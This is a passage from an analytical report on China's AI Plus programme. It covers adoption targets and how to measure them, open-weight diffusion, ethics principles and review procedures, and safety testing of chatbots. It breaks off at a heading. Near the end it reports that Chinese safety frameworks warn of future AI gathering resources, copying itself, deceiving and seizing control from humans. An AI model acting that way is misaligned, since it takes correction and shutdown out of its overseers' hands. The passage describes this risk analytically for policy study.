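The 70% target for 2027 in the State Council's Opinions applies only to smart devices and agents. The Opinions set no number for the integration of AI with the six fields. Some accounts treat the figures for devices and agents as shares of the economy. American Affairs, for example, gives the 2027 target as 70% "deep integration" of AI with the six fields.

Even on the correct reading, nobody outside the government seems to know how to calculate the rate. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether it covers the six fields or the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most said the text was unclear. The Chinese wording, which Shenzhen copied, is 新一代智能终端、智能体等应用普及率, roughly "the adoption rate of new-generation smart devices, agents and other applications". The character 等 ("and so on") leaves the list open, and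 the phrase doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of people, firms or machines.

An example with made-up numbers shows how much this matters. An imaginary country has 1,000 phones in use, 300 of them bought this year. The new phones include 225 with AI features, and 125 of the older phones have them too. The country also has 100 firms of equal size, 20 of them in key industries. Sixteen of those 20 firms and 14 of the other 80 use agents. At each firm that uses them, agents do 10% of the work.

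| What officials count | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in key industries that use an agent | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| New phones with AI | 225 ÷ 300 | 75% |
| All phones in use with AI | 350 ÷ 1,000 | 35% |
| All firms that use an agent | 30 ÷ 100 | 30% |
| All work that agents do | 30 × 10% ÷ 100 | 3% |

China has already met the 70% target if officials measure it by firms in key industries or by new phones, but it is far from meeting it on the other measures. The effect on the economy could be smaller still, since China would save about 1% of its total labour if agents cut the labour needed for their share of the work by a third.

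Sheehan considers the real targets close to impossible. That is surely right if the targets refer to all firms or all work. It is much less clear for new devices, because manufacturers can put an AI assistant on every phone they sell. Chinese shipments of smart devices, including AI phones and computers, passed 100 million in the first half of 2026, according to MIIT figures reported by Global Times.

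### How far use has spread by 2026

Most of the available numbers come from the government or state-owned companies. The clearest success is in public use. The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a state body that tracks internet use, estimated that more than 700 million people, about half the population, used generative AI by June 2026. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* (2026) reported that the figure had been 602 million six months earlier.

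People use generative AI mainly to ask questions. In the same CNNIC study, summarised in IT之家's *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破 7 亿人，普及率超 50%* (2026), 76% of users did this and 32.5% used AI for work summaries and meeting minutes. The Straits Times article gives the 76% as a share of China's internet users. There are more than 1.1 billion of them, so over 830 million people would be asking AI questions, more than CNNIC's total for all uses.

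Official figures for industry are much harder to reconcile. MIIT put adoption at over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue above 20 million yuan. The National Development and Reform Commission put AI's penetration of "key industries" at over 80%, but Xinhua's report of that figure didn't explain how it was calculated. The two agencies may be counting different firms, or one may be counting every industry in which anyone uses AI. MIIT's figure deserves more weight because its denominator is known, although it could include factories that use AI only in a single inspection camera.

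The highest figures come from the best factories. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international arm, reported that agents covered over 70% of business activities in "pioneer-level" smart factories, the top grade on MIIT's four-level scale. The share would be far lower in an average Chinese factory.

Token use has become another popular measure. The research institute of China Telecom, a state-owned company that sells computing services, expects the country to use 100 quadrillion tokens in 2026, according to The Standard's *China's token consumption to reach 100 quadrillion in 2026* (2026). For 700 million users, that is about 390,000 tokens per person per day, or several novels' worth of text. Most of it must come from programs exchanging text with other programs, including agents that reread their files at every step. Token use therefore measures how much text AI models process, whether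 or not the processing is useful.

The institute's forecast for 2030 is also unreliable. It expects 35 quintillion tokens, 350 times the 2026 figure, which would require about 4.3-fold growth each year. The Standard reports growth of nearly 12-fold a year, so at least one of the numbers is wrong.

China still has few active AI agents compared with generative AI users. TechNode's *China's active AI agents could reach 197 million by 2030, report says* (2026) puts the number of active agents at 4.95 million, about one for every 140 users.

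China looks weakest in cloud computing. The utilisation rate that Kendra Schaefer cited is less than half the American one. It comes from a state-backed think tank, but it is unflattering to China, so official boasting is not a concern. The rate does not measure AI use, but it matters because renting a model through the cloud is the easiest way for most firms to try one. Schaefer blames the low rate on state firms and government agencies, which have preferred to run their own machines. MIIT may be reinforcing the habit by promoting "all-in-one machines", servers that come with a Chinese model already installed. These let cautious state firms keep their data in-house, but they also spread scarce chips across many small sites, a dispersal the five-year plan is trying to reduce.

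Independent evidence on how deeply organisations use AI is scarce. In 2025 ChinAI, a newsletter run by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examined the rush by state firms and local governments to adopt DeepSeek's models. Sheehan quotes its description of that adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow". This assessment predates AI Plus, and nothing comparable has replaced it.

Yang Chao of the State Council's Development Research Center gave a similar explanation more recently in the China Daily article *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). Yang said the main obstacles to using AI in manufacturing are factories' need for good data and high reliability, the differences between production lines, and the cost of repeating projects at scale, rather than the limits of large models. Yang also expects AI's short-term contribution to growth to depend on investment in computing infrastructure.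 Building data centres could therefore add to growth before AI makes factories more efficient.

### Open-weight models as a tool of diffusion

Open-weight models remove some of these obstacles. A factory can download one for free, run it on its own servers and adapt it to its own machines without sending production data to a supplier. A small software firm can do the same and sell the result to many factories. This is why the State Council wants universities to give students course credit and teachers recognition for open-source contributions.

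Companies have their own reasons for releasing open models. In DigiChina's forum, Sun describes DeepSeek's open releases as a commercial bet that, when compute is scarce, it makes sense to give the model away and compete on efficiency. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) adds that developers can then charge for integration and support. Airbnb, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for its customer service agent.

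According to American Affairs, Hangzhou's city government pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. The city evidently gives industrial use priority over openness. National policy still favours openness, and even the draft export controls of October 2026 exempt AI technology that is already open source, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国常会* (2026).

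By MIIT's count, Chinese open models have been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to 家电网's *制造业AI应用普及率超30%，智能终端加快走向消费市场* (2026). Automated systems often download the same model again whenever they start up, so the total is a poor measure of how many people or firms use one. Brookings' finding that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in cumulative downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, is more useful because repeat downloads inflate both countries' totals.

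Chinese companies could stop releasing their models openly. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private, and Martin Chorzempa pointed out in DigiChina's forum that the five-year plan does not stop companies from doing so. If the best Chinese models become closed, factories will have to rent access to them or use older open ones.

### The case for wide use over being first

Ding, who teaches at George Washington University, has made the fullest argument that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. The 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* concerns general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and computers, which can improve almost every industry. The argument has three steps:

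1. A general-purpose technology raises a country's productivity a great deal only when many industries use it.
2. This takes decades, because firms must redesign their work around it and need many people with the skills to adapt it.
3. Over the long run, the country that adopts it most widely therefore gains more than the country that leads in inventing it.

Ding's historical examples support the third step. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States became the leading industrial economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools across American industry and the many ordinary mechanical engineers who could use them. In the 1980s Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in electronics, but American firms spread computers more widely through the rest of the economy.

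American Affairs traces the Chinese version of the argument to Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* (2018), in which the Taiwanese investor compared AI to electricity and expected most of the benefit to go to engineers who find uses for it. Lee thought AGI was decades or centuries away. According to Xinhua's *Chinese premier chairs State Council executive meeting* (2026), the State Council made application the official method on 16 October 2026, calling for China to use its broad industrial base and engineering strength to drive innovation "through practical applications".

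The second step is the most open to challenge. Unlike electricity, an advanced AI system might do part of the work of adapting itself to each firm. In that case, a country with much better models could catch up quickly in adoption. Better models could help with reliability and the cost of custom software, two of the obstacles Yang described, but they would not put sensors on old machines or persuade a hospital to share its records. The history so far supports Ding's argument, though none of the earlier technologies could write software.

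Ding's work is awkward support for Beijing, however, because Ding has also argued that China has a "diffusion deficit". On this view, analysts overrate China's technological power because they look at its inventions, and China is worse at spreading them. Sheehan disagrees and thinks China has spent 20 years using diffusion to climb into more advanced industries. The 2026 evidence partly supports both views. Seven hundred million people took up generative AI in a few years, which fits Sheehan's account, but low cloud use and the modest share of manufacturers using AI fit Ding's. China has been quick to adopt technology that people can install on their phones, and slower to adopt technology that requires organisations to change how they work.

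### Will the plan work?

Sheehan presents both sides but leans towards scepticism. Earlier campaigns succeeded because local governments had cash to spend and private investors followed them. By 2025 land sales had collapsed, and government revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19%. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. AI is also harder to adopt than the mobile payments and online orders of the 2015 "Internet Plus" campaign, for which a restaurant needed only a phone.

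The investment part of this forecast has not held up. CNNIC's report counted 1,255 AI investment deals in the first half of 2026, worth about 250 billion yuan (roughly $37 billion). Their value was 182% of the total for all of 2025, but the number of deals was only 78% of the 2025 total, so the average deal more than doubled in size. CNNIC's totals can't be compared with Sheehan's because the two count differently, but CNNIC's own series shows a sharp recovery. Much of the money may have gone to a few leading companies. Sheehan was more concerned about small specialist firms that fit AI into other businesses, and these figures don't show whether they have recovered.

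In Sheehan's optimistic case, Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen, which still have money, show that AI is profitable, and private firms then spread it elsewhere. China also has robot makers close to the factories that might use their products. However, Sheehan expects documents like the Opinions to have most of their effect within about two years, or by the autumn of 2027. If China does spread AI quickly, Sheehan would credit an economic recovery, cheaper technology and determined entrepreneurs. That claim is nearly impossible to test, because nobody can observe how China would have done without AI Plus.

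In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, treats the 70% and 90% targets as signals to officials and prefers to judge the plan by output per worker in each industry. That is a better test than counting robots, since a firm can buy a robot to please local officials. But it takes longer to show results, and other changes in the economy also affect output per worker.

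In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, describes two ways the plan could go wrong. AI may spread slowly because money runs short, cities waste it on duplicate projects or the technology disappoints. Or it may spread so fast that graduates lose the jobs they trained for before the government can respond. Taxi drivers in Wuhan have already protested against driverless taxis. Singer suggests that each point of growth from AI could bring a matching rise in social disruption, but offers no measurements to support this. The general worry is reasonable, and officials share it. The Opinions call for using AI to assess risks to employment.

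Chinese leaders have also recognised the danger of waste. Xi complained in July 2025 that every province seemed to want the same projects in AI, computing power and electric cars. In December 2026 Xinhua quoted the economist Zhu Keli, who recommended that mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics adopt AI first, because firms there can measure the benefit, and that schools, hospitals and government offices avoid rushing in. This advice is sensible, but officials competing to meet a percentage target have little reason to wait.

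### Does wide use help to build general AI?

The official theory is that applying AI improves the technology. Pan Helin, an economist who sits on an MIIT expert committee, explained in National Business Daily's *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (2026) that firms collect data as they use AI on real problems, then use the data to improve the next version. Pan thinks China should put its limited resources into uses that complete this loop instead of competing over model size. He gives the example of connected cars, where every journey adds to the data that train the driving software.

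Whether the loop leads towards general AI depends on what models can learn from the data. People's Daily's *China steps up efforts to advance AI-assisted manufacturing* (2026) describes how Shandong Jinxin, an air-conditioning company, put sensors on the fans it sells to textile workshops and trained software to adjust them. Readings from the fans help improve the fans, but a model could learn almost nothing about law or medicine from them.

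The theory is most plausible for robots. Embodied AI is short of data, as Zhu Jun pointed out, and working robots could supply some. If Shanghai puts 8,000 humanoids into factories, they could record millions of hours of handling objects, including their mistakes. Much of this data would be repetitive, because a factory robot may stack the same boxes all day. A few hundred robots in homes and hospitals might produce more varied data, though at greater risk to the people around them.

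Revenue is a less certain benefit. Paying customers could fund larger models, but Arcesati notes that many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit. Wide use also takes up chips, so when they are scarce, a company that serves more customers may have fewer left for training. China Telecom's institute expects inference, the running of finished models, to make up 80% of the country's demand for compute. Official figures put China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177% more than a year earlier. At full rated speed, that capacity could repeat the training of Kimi K2.5 in about 44 minutes, but it is divided among thousands of owners, and no single laboratory can use more than a small part.

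Open-weight models complicate the loop further because anyone can download and run them, which makes them spread quickly but cuts their developers off from much of the data and revenue that are supposed to improve them. When a factory runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own server, DeepSeek receives neither payment nor a record of what went wrong, though it may still benefit from improvements that outside researchers publish. The developer of a closed model such as Qwen4-Max receives both data and revenue from its use.

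## Ethics and social philosophy in the national programme

In its Opinions, the State Council called for AI in classrooms, care homes and police work, and told ministries to refine the "codes of ethics" for AI. In Chinese policy, the word "ethics" (伦理, *lunli*) covers three things: principles, which are short lists of values written by expert committees; reviews at universities and companies, in which a committee can stop a project; and debate among Party theorists, philosophers and a few AI scientists about what AI is for.

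Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Daly, Hagendorff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* that ethical debate close to the engineers can change what an organisation does, but has to stay narrow and practical. Debate further from the engineers can make radical demands but usually has hardly any effect.

### The principles of 2019 and 2021

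BAAI, then about six months old, released the Beijing AI Principles on 25 May 2019. Peking University, Tsinghua, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry league that includes Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent joined it, according to Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019). Zeng Yi, the specialist in brain-inspired AI, led the drafting. BAAI's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* has 15 entries, seven on research, three on use and five on governance. Some are quite specific, such as that people should be able to withdraw their data when a system affects their rights in unexpected ways, and that developers should be cautious about applications that could have a huge effect on employment.

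The last entry mentions AGI and superintelligence but does not recommend building them. It encourages continuous research on their potential risks and "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial to society and nature.

Three weeks later, on 17 June, an expert committee set up by the science ministry published eight national principles, which DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gives in full. The principles refer only to risks from "increasingly advanced AI". New America's *Translation* lists Zeng and Huang Tiejun, BAAI's director, among the committee's members, so the committee must have known the Beijing wording. The committee, which also included company scientists and lawyers, most likely chose its phrase because nobody would need to define it, but its discussions are not public.

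The same committee issued the more detailed Ethical Norms for New Generation AI on 25 September 2021. They apply to individuals and organisations, and set separate duties for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI.

| | Beijing AI Principles | National governance principles | Ethical norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2019 | June 2019 | September 2021 |
| Content | 15 principles | 8 principles | 6 basic and 18 specific requirements |
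| On human control | Make systems more controllable | Make systems controllable and, gradually, auditable | People may refuse an AI service, leave it or stop the system at any time |
| On responsibility | Developers should consider the effects of their products | Developers, users and others share it | Humans always bear the final responsibility |
| Penalties | None | None | None |

The 2021 norms are the most useful of the three to an engineer, because an engineer can check whether a product meets their requirement for a way to stop it. They also advise officials that managers should not chase quick results and that nobody should underestimate or exaggerate the ethical risks. The AI Plus targets have made this advice harder to follow.

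### How an ethics review works

The review system was first designed as much for medicine and the life sciences as for AI. In March 2022 the Party and the State Council called for ethics governance across all science. In September 2023 ten bodies, including the science commission of the Central Military Commission, issued general rules for reviews. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) is a translation of these rules. MIIT and nine other departments issued rules specific to AI in April 2026, and Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an English version of them.

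They cover AI research and development in China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Three kinds of project also need a second look from outside experts:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- models and applications that can sway public opinion or mobilise people;
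- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

This list sorts projects by their effects, and neither AGI nor general AI appears on it. A laboratory therefore does not need outside experts just because it trains a very general model.

A review goes through these steps:

1. The project leader applies to the organisation's own ethics committee. The application describes the algorithms, data sources, funding and intended users, assesses the risks, sets out an emergency plan and includes a signed promise to follow the rules. An organisation without a suitable committee hires an ethics service centre, which local governments may set up for the purpose.
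2. The committee decides whether to accept the application, and by which procedure. Two members can handle a project no riskier than daily life. In a public emergency the whole review should take no more than 72 hours.
3. In the general procedure, at least five members meet. The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. They examine human well-being, fairness, controllability, transparency, traceability and privacy.
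4. Within 30 days of accepting the application, the committee approves the project, asks for changes or refuses. The applicant has three working days to appeal.
5. If the project is on the list, the organisation applies for a panel of experts, usually from the provincial government. The panel has 30 days to check whether the committee's opinion was sound, and the committee then makes the final decision.
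6. The committee checks approved projects at least once a year, or every six months for those on the list. It can suspend or end them.

Anyone who violates the Measures faces penalties under existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. The Measures add no fine of their own, so a committee that approves a manipulative product faces little risk of a penalty unless one of those laws also applies.

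### One project under review

Suppose a 40-person company wants to develop a tabletop talking companion for old people who live alone. It would chat, remind its owner to take medicine, and speak more gently when the owner sounded sad. The State Council encourages such products, and its AI Plus Opinions list emotional comfort, companionship and elder care among AI's important roles.

The company has no ethics committee, so it hires a service centre. Its risk assessment has to say that an owner might stop phoning her children, that she might skip a dose because the machine reassured her, and that a thief might steal the recordings. Because these risks go beyond those of ordinary life, the company can't use the short procedure.

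At the meeting, one reviewer asks whether the speech recognition works for people who speak only a local dialect, since a device that misunderstands them would be unfair as well as useless. Another asks whether the owner can switch off the mood detection. Two of the review criteria then conflict. Traceability requires detailed logs, so that somebody can find out why the machine gave bad advice, but privacy requires keeping as little as possible of what a lonely person says at home. The Measures require both and don't rank them. The reviewers might settle on keeping the medicine reminders for a year and deleting conversations after a week. On day 30 they approve the project on that condition.

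Whether the companion also needs outside experts is debatable. A brain implant is clearly a system that combines a person and a machine, but a speaker on a table may not count as one. If the centre decides that the companion does, the company applies to the province, and someone other than the centre must do the second examination, because a centre may not do both for the same project. The whole process then takes about two months, plus time for changes.

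The company may be able to skip the expert review, however. Article 26 of the Measures exempts activities that already go through registration, filing or licensing if the regulator checks ethics as part of that process. Separate rules for human-like AI services, in force since 15 July 2026, include security assessments and algorithm filing. If the filing for companions covers ethics, this companion would not need review by an outside ethics panel. The centre's regular checks would continue.

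The weak point of this review system is that reviewers have ties to the applicants. A committee works inside the organisation whose project it judges, and a service centre works on commission from the applicant. The Measures require organisations to ensure that their committees are independent, but do not require committees to publish their decisions, so outsiders cannot compare committees' standards.

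### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Before April 2026, an AI laboratory went through the same general review as a laboratory working with human cells. MIIT published a draft of the AI rules for comment in August 2025 and the final version the following spring. The ministry's science and technology department explained that the final text adapted the general rules' scope, application papers, review criteria and simplified procedure to AI. The department presented the service centres and Article 26 largely as relief for companies, especially small ones.

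The Measures do not require companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs, which translated them, writes that companies must now do so. Article 26 instead lets a filing replace part of the review.

In May MIIT launched pilots in provinces that already have national AI test zones. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) reports that officials there are to write provincial rules, help organisations set up committees, build service centres and develop technical standards from the results. The notice cites algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as reasons for acting. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that a vice-minister, Xin Guobin, said in August that several cities were being organised to carry out reviews. It gives no figures for projects reviewed, changed or refused, so it is unclear how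 much the committees affect the projects they review.

### Marx in the AI Plus Opinions

The first sentence of the State Council's Opinions explains in Marxist terms what the country wants AI for, which none of the review criteria does. The State Council wants AI to "drive revolutionary leaps for productive forces" and to transform the relations of production (CSET translation, *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation*, 2025).

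Productive forces are what a society produces with, including labour, tools, machines and knowledge. Relations of production are the arrangements between people, such as who owns the machines, who gives the orders and who receives the proceeds. Marx thought that the productive forces tend to grow until the old relations hold them back and have to change. In his best-known illustration, the hand-mill gives you a society with a feudal lord, and the steam-mill one with an industrial capitalist. On this theory, AI is a new productive force comparable to the steam-mill, and Chinese society must reorganise itself around it.

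The Opinions cover the forces of production in much more detail than the relations of production. They call for "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from advanced technology, and explain how to create them in farming, industry and services. On the relations of production, the most concrete proposal is to explore paying people or firms that supply data according to the value it adds, and sharing revenue with them. The Opinions also include stock options for talented staff, new ways of combining human workers with software, and the assessments of risks to employment. A more traditional Marxist approach would have started with who owns the models. The Opinions leave ownership with the companies that built them, perhaps because the programme depends on private investment.

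Another of the Opinions' guiding ideas is "people-centred" development (以人民为中心). Here *renmin* means "the people" as a political body, which the Party represents in official theory. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, written for foreigners, uses 以人为本, which puts human beings first and does not have the same political sense. Translators often use "people-centred" for both, so English readers can easily misread the domestic phrase. That phrase can justify a system that benefits the population as a whole but does some harm to individuals, which is awkward for a reviewer who is supposed to protect one person's privacy.

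The Opinions use the philosophical-sounding term "human-machine symbiosis" (人机共生) as the heading for a passage on local government, which covers smarter city infrastructure, faster paperwork and AI in public bidding. The next passage proposes a public security system made up of "natural persons, digital humans, and intelligent robots". The State Council also wants more "AI social experiments", trials in which researchers study what happens to a community as it adopts AI. These could give social scientists substantive work.

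### AI for good and the philosophers

The official name for the view that AI should be steered towards human benefit is "AI for good" (智能向善). The 2023 Initiative explains it as obeying applicable international law, following values such as peace, fairness, democracy and freedom, and keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists and organised criminals. It also calls on large countries to be prudent about military AI. Few governments would object to these principles, but they don't help an engineer choose between two designs.

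The State Council seems to know that the theory is unfinished. Under the heading of science, the Opinions call for research on how AI affects people's judgement and ethical norms, and for scholars to "explore development of a theoretical system" of AI for good. They also call for philosophers and social scientists to collaborate with machines and organise their research differently. This request is unusual in an economic programme, and its place in the text suggests that the government regards philosophy partly as another field for applying AI.

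In July 2026 Yang Qingfeng and colleagues at Fudan University published a report on risk and ethics in the age of superintelligence. Their advisers included Liu Yongmou and Yan Hongxiu, who have both written about what "general AI" means. Academic philosophers in Shanghai can therefore discuss superintelligence by name at the government's AI conference, although the ministries' ethics rules do not cover it.

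### A heart for machines

Confucian ideas have a smaller place in the official texts. The Opinions call for AI to help schools teach each student according to ability (因材施教), a phrase that Chinese teachers trace to Confucius. The fuller Confucian accounts of AI come from scientists, especially Zhu Songchun and Zeng Yi.

Zhu, the director of BIGAI, describes his aim as 为机器立心, "establishing a heart-mind for machines". The phrase adapts a line by the eleventh-century Confucian philosopher Zhang Zai, who wanted scholars to establish a heart-mind for heaven and earth. In classical Chinese thought, people both think and feel with the heart, or *xin* (心). Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, held that everyone is born with the beginnings of compassion, shame, courtesy and a sense of right and wrong, and must cultivate them.

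Zhu treats the heart-mind (*xin*) as the source of a machine's values, and this idea underlies BIGAI's value functions. He pairs *xin* with *li* (理), the principles by which the world works, reviving an old dispute between Confucian schools over which of the two comes first.

The analogy fails at an important point because Mencius thought people already have the beginnings of virtue, whereas a machine gets its values from its makers. The idea of *xin* doesn't determine which values the makers should choose. The recent paper on household agents uses seven values from a modern psychologist, not Mencius, and omits tradition.

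Confucian ethics could still change how a committee thinks about the talking companion. Confucius complained that people call it filial to feed their parents, though they also feed their dogs and horses, and said that without respect the two are no different. A reviewer who took this seriously would ask whether the machine helps children look after their mother or lets them stop. None of the six official criteria leads directly to that question.

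Zhu's public remarks are closer to government language. People's Daily Online's *'AI Plus' shapes a new form of intelligent economy* (2026) quotes Zhu in October on staying true to "putting people first and promoting AI for good" and on AI Plus as a change in "civilizational values". Zhu also said that AI in industry is not about replacing people with machines. The article's example is an asphalt factory in Shandong where AI cut manual operations in the control room by more than 80% and on-site work by more than a third. It doesn't mention what happened to the workers, so the example doesn't test Zhu's claim.

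### Harmony with living machines

Zeng's central idea is harmony (和谐), which in Confucian thought requires difference. The *Analects* praise the person who harmonises with others without becoming the same as them, and an ancient commentary compares harmony to a stew, which would be dull with only one ingredient. The Beijing AI Principles apply this idea to governance under the slogan "Optimizing Symbiosis" and call for cooperation between countries and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race".

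The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which hosts those principles, later went much further in its *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023). The document defines AGI and superintelligence by comparison with people across all cognitive functions, which is clearer than anything in the national plans. It also states that both, unlike present-day machine intelligence, "have life".

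That is a very large claim, because an intelligent system does not have to grow, reproduce or keep itself alive, and matching people at reasoning would give it none of those abilities. If the claim is right, people might have duties towards AI, and ethics would no longer concern only AI's effects on people. It would also clash with the 2021 norms, under which people may stop a system at any time and AI always stays under human control, since switching off a living partner would raise moral questions that switching off a tool does not. The government has not adopted this view. Its 2019 principles and 2021 norms refer to "human-machine harmony", but they also demand control over AI.

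"Harmony" also has a political history in China. The Party made a "harmonious society" its goal in the 2000s, and internet users soon began to joke that censored posts had been "harmonised". A foreign reader may reasonably wonder whether an AI document uses the word in its philosophical or its political sense.

### The international plan of July 2026

On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, MIIT and other bodies presented an action plan on international AI ethics governance. Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026) lists the plan's five areas: ethics throughout the life of an AI system, controls that match the level of risk, "agile" governance, cooperation along the industrial chain, and a favourable social environment. China drew up the plan within the framework of the UN's Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, and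 describes it as a public good for the rest of the world.

Much of this repeats domestic policy for a foreign audience. Agile governance was the last of the eight national principles of 2019, and the 2021 norms already aimed to bring ethics into the whole AI life cycle. The 2023 Initiative asked other countries to put ethics first and set up their own reviews. The new parts are practical plans by MIIT to help developing countries build the capacity to govern AI ethics, and to encourage companies to release open-source tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy or correct bias. Developing countries could use such tools whatever they think of China's political system.

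Under the plan, countries are to act according to their own national conditions, so even a government that regards criticism of its leader as unethical could support it without changing anything. Xinhua's account does not mention signatories, deadlines, a body to check progress, AGI or superintelligence. The agency reported in August that "numerous countries" had responded actively, but it named none.

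The state planning body and other departments issued a second plan the same day, on AI cooperation in general. Ethics is one of its eight areas. In Global Times' *China issues action plan for AI cooperation, development* (2026), Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade ministry institute, said that AI for good was the plan's fundamental principle, and that it would keep technology from being "driven solely by commercial interests".

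### Does the ethics serve the Party?

The sharpest criticism of the national programme's approach to ethics is that its main purpose is to protect the Party's rule. According to CSET's introduction to its translation of the August 2025 draft *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, review committees must confirm that a technology does not endanger human lives or "undermine the Communist Party-led social order".

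The final rules give this description some support. They cover risks to "public order" and require outside experts to review models that can influence "social consciousness". But the six criteria that committees apply do not mention the Party or ideology. They include biased training data, software that exploits workers, and whether users can intervene in a system's operation. Even Banyuetan, a magazine that the Party's propaganda department commissions, gave algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes, rather than subversion, as its examples of ethical risk in a July article.

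The critics have stronger evidence outside the review system. The 2017 plan, which set the first targets for ethical norms, also called for AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and gave it an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability, in DigiChina's translation. The generative AI rules of 2023 require providers to uphold "core socialist values". The 2023 Initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, but it does so in a paragraph about interference in other countries.

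China's new rules on human-like AI companions both protect users and restrict political speech. According to World Journal's *AI擬人化互動服務 中國官方明確7大活動禁區*, officials based them on the principles of putting people first and AI for good. The rules require providers to protect children, old people and personal data. They also forbid services to generate content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, so a companion will not discuss the fall of the Party.

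Staff at the Academy's Institute of Physics received the full text of the new review rules in the May issue of a Party-discipline bulletin, printed after notices about officials who had broken spending rules. To a physicist reading that issue, AI ethics must have looked like another matter on which the Party could discipline staff. Still, the rules did reach the laboratories, and many ethical codes do not.

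The claim that the ethics reviews serve mainly to police opinion goes too far. Censorship in China does not need ethics committees, because the Cyberspace Administration already controls what a public chatbot may say. If the government had designed the reviews chiefly for censorship, it would hardly have let companies skip the expert step for products that regulators already keep on file and assess. The critics are largely right about chatbots, since much of the ethics check can pass to the regulator that also censors them. But a committee reviewing a surgical robot or hiring software asks much the same questions as a European or American one would.

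The critics' case is strongest when the user is the state. The Measures regulate research and development, and require universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies to run reviews. A company that develops software for tracking people from camera to camera would probably need approval, but it is unclear whether the police who buy the software and decide whom to track would need any.

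## Safety, security and keeping AI under human control

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In AI policy, it covers protection from accidents, foreign attacks and threats to the Party's rule. A minister who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* could therefore mean testing dangerous models or tightening censorship.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and translators who choose one can mislead readers. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, publishes the main guidance on AI risk under the English title *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Foreign readers may expect a document about accidents, but the committee usually works on defence against hackers.

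### One test for three dangers

A public chatbot must pass a security assessment before launch under the generative AI measures of 2023. TC260 wrote the first detailed instructions for this assessment in February 2024. The instructions list 31 risks, and the chatbot's developer has to prepare at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them.

| Kind of risk | Risks listed | Minimum number of questions |
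|---|---|---|
| Breaches of core socialist values, such as inciting subversion | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
| Business offences, such as leaking trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Harm to individuals, such as breaches of privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers, in sensitive services such as medical information | 2 | 40 |

A company that wants to launch a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their medicines must cover three dangers in the same assessment. One is an accident, such as a wrong dose, which belongs in the last row. Another is a remark about overthrowing the socialist system, which belongs in the first row. Other parts of the instructions deal with the third danger, attack. They require the company to watch for malicious inputs, assess the supply of its chips and software, and build only on a foundation model that the regulator has on file, which in practice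 rules out American models.

The instructions do not weigh political and accuracy questions equally. The pass mark is 90% on a sample of at least 1,000 questions. If a company used the minimum of 40 accuracy questions in a bank of 2,000, a chatbot that got them all wrong would lose about two points in a hundred and still pass, while one that failed all 400 political questions would lose 20 and fail. A separate bank contains questions that the model must decline to answer, with a required refusal rate of 95%. A company can test dosage far more thoroughly, but this rule doesn't require it.

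### Loss of control in the Safety Governance Framework

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), which is addressed mainly to companies, already listed among the ethical risks a future AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans.

The 2025 version warned more vividly of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" after which AI might end up "competing with humanity for control", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). The Cyberspace Administration released the 2026 version on 14 September, at the opening of National Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. According to *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), this version concentrates on agents and embodied AI and names loss of control as a core risk. It also describes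 AI as increasingly capable of deception.

In two years the danger went from being listed among distant possibilities to being treated as a core risk of products already on sale. Still, the Framework only advises developers, service providers and users, and a laboratory that ignores the advice breaks no law. It could matter more later, because TC260 also writes the standards that regulators use to judge companies, as it did for chatbots.

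### Xi's call for human control

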